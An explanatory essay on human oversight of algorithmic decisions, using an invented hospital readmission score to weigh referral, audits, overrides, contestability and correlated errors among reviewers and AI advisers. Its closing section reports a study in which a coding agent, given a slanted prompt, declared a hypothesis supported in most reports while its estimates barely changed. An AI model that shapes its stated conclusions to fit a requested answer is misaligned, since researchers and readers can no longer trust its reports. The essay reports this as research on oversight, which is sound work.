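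Referral applies the same idea to the reviewer's workload by having software choose which cases a person examines. At the invented hospital, the physician has time to check 30 of the 900 unmarked patients. If she picks them at random, about two of them will return. If the 100 unmarked patients with the highest scores have a 20 percent risk of returning and she picks her 30 from that group, about six will return.

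If software refers only the cases it is unsure about, nobody may see its confident mistakes. In Allegheny County, for example, a rule that referred only borderline scores would have missed the lowest of the faulty scores. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists the belief that systems will hand atypical cases to a person as a flawed assumption about oversight. Systems should therefore refer some cases at random, even though most of those checks will find no mistakes.

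### Measures outside the interface

**Protected time** gives reviewers a chance to use any of these designs. A hospital can compare its cost directly with the value of the mistakes reviewers catch. But extra time does not guarantee better judgement. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people spent longer on highlighted advice and on advice without an answer than on advice with a reminder, but their results were not clearly better. Protected time is most useful when the reviewer can also get information the software lacks, for example from the patient.

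Rewards for accuracy can make people more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake relied on AI advice less and overrode it more often. A hospital would have to reward correct acceptances as well as correct overrides, because rewarding only overrides would give staff a reason to disagree more.

**Practice on cases with known errors** gives people feedback they rarely get in daily work. A nurse could review 20 past patients each month, five of them with wrong recommendations, and learn immediately which of the five she had missed. This trains the skill more directly than a lecture on automation bias, though the trials above did not test it. Errors should be about as common in practice cases as in real work, or staff may learn to be too suspicious or too trusting.

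Auditing a sample of accepted recommendations also gives staff a reason to check before accepting. Audits work slowly, and one done a month after the decision comes too late to help that patient. To improve judgement as well as enforce rules, the auditor has to tell staff what they missed.

**Institutionalised distrust**, proposed by Johann Laux of the University of Oxford, means designing oversight on the assumption that the overseers may fail. Laux draws on democratic government, which does not rely on every official being wise or honest. The EDPS includes the idea among its practical approaches to oversight. At a hospital, it could mean that one person reviews a case, another audits the review, a third can suspend the software, and patients can object.

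The framework by Gaube and colleagues, including Laux, similarly separates people who correct individual outputs from people who look for patterns across many cases. A month's totals may clearly show a slow decline in accuracy that no nurse could notice in one patient.

The strength of this approach is that no single reviewer has to be reliable. But it needs more staff and slows decisions, and an extra layer adds little if its members assume somebody else has checked. Constant suspicion could also drive staff back to whichever choice seems easiest to defend.

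### A pilot for the readmission score

The invented hospital could start by listing a few facts for and against follow-up beside each score, such as a booked infusion, a new medicine or a patient who lives alone, with links to the entries in the record. The physician would get five protected hours for cases where the nurse disagrees with the score, for the highest-scoring unmarked patients and for a small random sample. Staff would also do the monthly practice cases.

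The design could leave out compulsory waiting, sliders for adjusting the score and a second score from the same vendor. A traffic-light indicator might be worth adding later if tests on old records showed it could identify wrong recommendations.

To find out whether the new screen works, the hospital could randomly assign staff to use either it or the old one, then give both groups the same practice cases. The ideal cases would be patients discharged before the hospital had a follow-up programme, because they all received ordinary care and their records show who came back. The hospital should measure how often staff override wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones, separately for marked and unmarked patients. It should also record how long each case takes.

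A small pilot could easily mislead. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 55 percent in the share of wrong recommendations that staff override, the hospital would need each group to see about 170 wrong recommendations. If each person saw five a month, a group of 12 would reach that number in three months. The hospital would need somewhat more than this, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

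Even a clear rise in correct overrides might not justify the new screen. Suppose each group of staff reviews 500 marked patients, of whom 350 would stay well without follow-up and 150 would return. Staff using the old screen withhold follow-up from 70 of the patients who would stay well and 15 of those who would return. With the new screen, these numbers are 105 and 30. Correct overrides rise by half, but wrong ones double. If a missed return is four times as bad as a wasted follow-up, overriding goes from a net gain of 10 units to a net loss of 15, and the hospital should keep the old screen.

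## Should a person always have the last word?

If no screen, training or extra time makes the physician's overrides do more good than harm, the hospital has to consider whether she should keep the right to override. That depends on why she has it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons in *Humans in the Loop* why lawmakers might put a person into an automated process, and better decisions are one of them. The person may also be there to take over in a breakdown, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, answer for the result, stand in for human values, slow things down, preserve a job, or help people deal with the system.

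People who weigh these reasons differently reach four main positions. Some hold that a person must always be able to override the algorithm. Others would give authority to the person or the algorithm, depending on which performs better in that kind of case. Ben Green wants institutions to justify the algorithm first, and to show that oversight works. The fourth position gives authority to the people who set thresholds, audit results and can withdraw the system.

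### The case for always allowing an override

Every statistical tool will be used on some people it does not fit. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion. For a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, the estimate is wrong, and a physician who knows this can correct it. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that medical AI is reliable only on conditions that are common in its training data. They describe classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages that raised far too many false alarms on X-rays of children's wrists, where the bones are still growing. Their evidence on general-purpose language models is thinner, and one prominent example is how five models from 2025 interpreted a single brain scan.

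Other reasons for a right to override apply even when the software is correct. Someone should answer for the decision, and a person who loses a benefit may want a human being to have considered her case and be able to change the result. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. But they also find that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. Their argument therefore supports having people make some decisions without an algorithm's score at least as much as it supports a right to override one.

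The World Medical Association, which represents physicians, calls for physician-led care in its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), but accepts that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks if people remain accountable.

The argument from unusual cases has a practical weakness, because a general right to override covers ordinary cases too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are unusual and the software is wrong about 15 of them. The physician corrects 12 of those mistakes, but she also overrides 40 recommendations about ordinary patients, 10 rightly and 30 wrongly. In total, she fixes 22 mistakes and makes 30 new ones. If she had overridden only in the unusual cases, she would have fixed 12 mistakes and made no new ones.

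The hospital could therefore let her override only if she names a relevant fact that the software did not have. This would stop some of the 30 bad overrides, but probably not all. A reviewer can nearly always find such a fact and may give it too much weight, as the less skilled bail judges did with an out-of-state address.

### The case for whoever decides better

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that officials should compare software with the people who now do the job rather than with perfection. They list fatigue, faulty memory, prejudice and groupthink as problems with human decisions in a shorter essay for The Regulatory Review, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022). Slow decisions also do harm. In early 2022 the US tax authority estimated that it still had to process as many as 35 million returns from the previous year. Coglianese and Lai would use software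 only where an agency can state its goal precisely, has relevant and current data, and has confirmed that the software improves on existing practice.

Preferring human judgement can lead to worse results. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq (2020) writes that Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions and found defective pipes far less often.

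Reviewers have also lowered the accuracy of good systems in experiments. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people trying to detect lies with the help of a model that was right 90 percent of the time were right only 76 percent of the time. GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who could consult it, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4. Reviewers therefore probably make the result worse in a growing number of tasks.

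An organisation can use human judgement without giving anyone an override. In one arrangement that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses, a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. If each person is right with probability *h*, the system with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated, the final decision is right with probability

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

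If a second person decides whenever the first person and the system disagree, the final decision is right when the first person and the system are both right, when only the two people are right, or when the first person is wrong but the other two are right. If each person is right 75 percent of the time and the system is right 85 percent of the time, the final decision is right 88 percent of the time, which is better than a person or the system alone. The advantage over the system disappears once the system reaches 90 percent. At 95 percent, the final decision is right only 92 percent of the time, so the organisation would do better to follow the system.

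All of this assumes that people agree on what makes a decision better. The Taiwanese readmission model could become more accurate every year and still direct help to patients whose return was already planned. Even a bail algorithm that predicted new arrests perfectly could not determine how much risk justifies jailing someone. Huq, who finds no general justification for a right to a human decision, would still keep machines out of decisions that require moral judgement or have no good measure of success.

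### Which reasons survive a better system?

If the software in the invented hospital became clearly more accurate than the physicians, some reasons for giving physicians the last word would no longer be convincing, while others would support a different kind of authority.

| Reason for a human override | What remains if the system is more accurate |
|---|---|
| Correcting everyday mistakes | Little, unless reviewers can tell which recommendations are wrong |
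| Handling unusual cases | A right to override when the reviewer knows something relevant that the software does not |
| Coping with breakdowns | A power to stop the system, which few people need to hold |
| Responsibility | A named person who answers for the system, though not necessarily in each case |
| Dignity | A hearing before a person, above all where the decision is a moral judgement |
| Contesting the decision | A right for the person affected, and someone with the power to grant the challenge |
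| Slowing decisions down | A pause before decisions that are hard to reverse |

Responsibility can move to whoever chose the system, as long as authority and blame move together. Crootof and colleagues describe the US Navy destroyer USS *John McCain*, whose confusing steering controls contributed to a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. Keeping a person in charge of each decision had given the Navy someone to blame, but it had not held the people who bought the system accountable.

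Protecting a patient's dignity is harder to delegate to an audit committee, because the committee never meets the patient. But the person harmed by a wrong override may not be the one who wanted human attention. A hospital could let each patient choose whether a physician or the software has the last word on her own follow-up. Giving a defendant the same choice in a bail hearing would be much harder to justify, because a mistaken release can hurt other people.

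### Green's case against relying on oversight

Comparing software alone with software plus a reviewer leaves out the option of no longer using the software. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of its unreviewed accusations were wrong, as were 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* puts the first figure at about 85 percent and calls the second not much better than a coin flip. That comparison is unfair to the reviewers, because if one claimant in 20 had cheated, accusing people by coin flip would be wrong 95 percent of the time. The reviewers made a terrible system much better, but nearly half of the accusations they reviewed were still false.

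In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that requiring human review can keep government algorithms in use. He examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for meaningful human involvement. He concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, and that the policies give officials and the public a false sense of security. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more objective than its staff, then answer critics by pointing out that staff have the final say. Austria's employment service, for example, called its algorithm precise and objective, but also only a "second opinion".

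Green finds the same contradiction in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's errors, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify those changes.

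He proposes two stages. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, and show by experiment that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its council to approve surveillance technology in this way. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate they became. For the rest, the answer would depend on how far the algorithm can be trusted and how much discretion the decision needs:

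- If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the algorithm should mostly decide.
- If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide without it.
- In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

Green therefore agrees with Coglianese and Lai more than readers might expect from his criticism of algorithms. He warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse where a trustworthy algorithm applies simple rules.

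His claim that people oversee algorithms badly is a little too sweeping, given the results from Allegheny County and the Wisconsin bail trial, but his argument about legitimacy does not depend on it. Even perfect reviewers could not make an unjust use of an algorithm just, and their success would make that use harder to oppose. The main weakness of his proposal is that it places the burden of proof on the new system but not on existing human practice. In Flint, that could have meant digging in the wrong places while a better tool awaited approval. Agencies should test both the new system and existing practice against the same measure of success.

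The Social Science Research Council reports that bills requiring human review have continued to appear in US states in 2026, and that Washington has passed a law requiring review by a physician. Under Green's proposal, lawmakers would also need evidence that the physicians catch mistakes.

### Authority over the rules

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term "human over the loop" for someone who sets a system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. This person may affect far more people than a reviewer does. In the invented hospital, the physician offered follow-up to ten unmarked patients, three of whom would have returned. If the manager lowered the cut-off to mark 50 more patients, and a fifth of them would have returned, she would reach ten such patients but need 50 more follow-up places. A larger share of the physician's places went to patients who would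 have returned, but only the manager could reach so many of them.

Systematic faults are also easier to see across many cases. An auditor with 1,000 records may be able to tell that the software underestimates risk for people who live alone, which a nurse cannot tell from one patient. The auditor's finding can then protect every later patient, including those whose nurse is too busy to override the software.

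Relying on audits and committees puts patients with rare or urgent problems at risk, because an audit comes too late to help them and a committee may accept average results that hide their cases. The hospital would therefore still need someone on the ward who can stop an obviously dangerous decision, in addition to the independent auditor in the table of rights.

### A right to challenge the decision

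Ji objects that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional making the decision and neglects the person affected, who also needs to be able to understand and question it. That person may care more about whether they can get the result changed than about whether the professional could have overridden the software.

That right is called contestability. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes it from recourse, where the person accepts the decision as correct and wants to know how to get a better one. A lender that tells an applicant to earn £2,000 more offers recourse. If the lender has recorded her income wrongly, she needs to contest the decision.

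A human reviewer can make a decision harder to contest. The applicant then has to find out how the reviewer used the score as well as how the software produced it, and reviewers often cannot say how much the score influenced them. Human intervention is no substitute for a right to contest. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that UK law lists the two separately.

According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), a real chance to challenge a decision requires an accessible way to do so, an impartial reconsideration by a set deadline, an explanation, and a remedy. Someone therefore still needs the authority to override the decision, but that person need not be the first reviewer.

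Appeals have their own biases because those who appeal are not always those the system has wronged. Psyche's essay warns that wealthier families would be better able to appeal the exam grades that algorithms helped to set in 2020. Appeals can also increase the number of mistakes. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Thirty of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 20 win, while 200 of the others appeal and 30 win. The appeals correct 20 mistakes and add 30. The essay therefore argues that a right to a "well-calibrated instrument", enforced by compulsory audits or an ombudsman, would be better.

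Audits and appeals catch different errors, though. An audit can show that the software is wrong about 10 percent of claimants without revealing that one woman's file lists the wrong income. She may be the only person who knows about that mistake. A sensible office would hear her appeal and also check a random sample of claimants who did not appeal.

A right to challenge the readmission score would be a poor substitute for an override. Most of the 900 unmarked patients would not know that software had scored them, and an appeal that took six weeks would end after the 30-day readmission window. A right to challenge suits decisions such as loans and benefits, where people learn the result and can wait a little for a correction.

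### When several approvals are one judgement

An organisation that distrusts a single reviewer may ask for two or three approvals. Suppose each reviewer misses 60 percent of wrong recommendations. If two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 36 of every 100 wrong recommendations. If a persuasive score misleads them in the same cases, both will miss 60, and the second reviewer will catch nothing that the first missed.

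The effect grows with the number of advisers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 will be wrong about once in 20 million cases. In simulations with correlated errors, this happened about once in 2,000 cases when the correlation was 0.2 and once in 66 when it was 0.5. The person reading the unanimous verdict could not tell from it that the advisers were wrong.

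Using models from different companies may not solve this. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. When *n* equally accurate estimates have errors with correlation *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

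independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent models. Some of that correlation reflects surprises that no forecaster could have predicted, so it is not all shared bias. Spiro also found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to skilled human forecasters, but the test could easily have missed a small effect.

People influence one another in a similar way. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that two forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two from different teams. Forecasters who shared only their training showed no such increase. Teams may not have formed at random, so this is only an association, but it suggests that a second reviewer, like an auditor, should decide before she sees the score or the first reviewer's answer.

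*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of whether AI agents make independent work more alike. Two programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, each made 20 attempts to work out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed for the same question. The agents did not settle on one method. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex over its 20 attempts. Both produced estimates broadly in line with the human ones.

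The two agents' analyses were still more like each other than like those of the human teams. The agents typically shared 55 percent of their methodological choices with each other, while Codex shared 45 percent with the human teams and Claude Code shared 38 percent. One analysis from each agent would give a journal somewhat less independent evidence than two human teams might. The agents worked alone, so the study does not measure how similar researchers' analyses would become if they used the agents.

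Instructions had a much larger effect on the conclusions. When the researchers told the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of reports in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent. Codex's share rose only from 15 to 25 percent. Ten teams using the same slanted prompt could therefore publish the same conclusion from quite different analyses, and a reader might take the varied methods as a sign that the teams had reached it independently.

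Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to reports that no longer included a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support. But Claude Code also declared support in at least six of the eight runs that did include such a rule, so a rule the agent writes for itself offers little protection. A research team would have to write the rule before the agent starts, and then check the estimates against it instead of approving the agent's summary.
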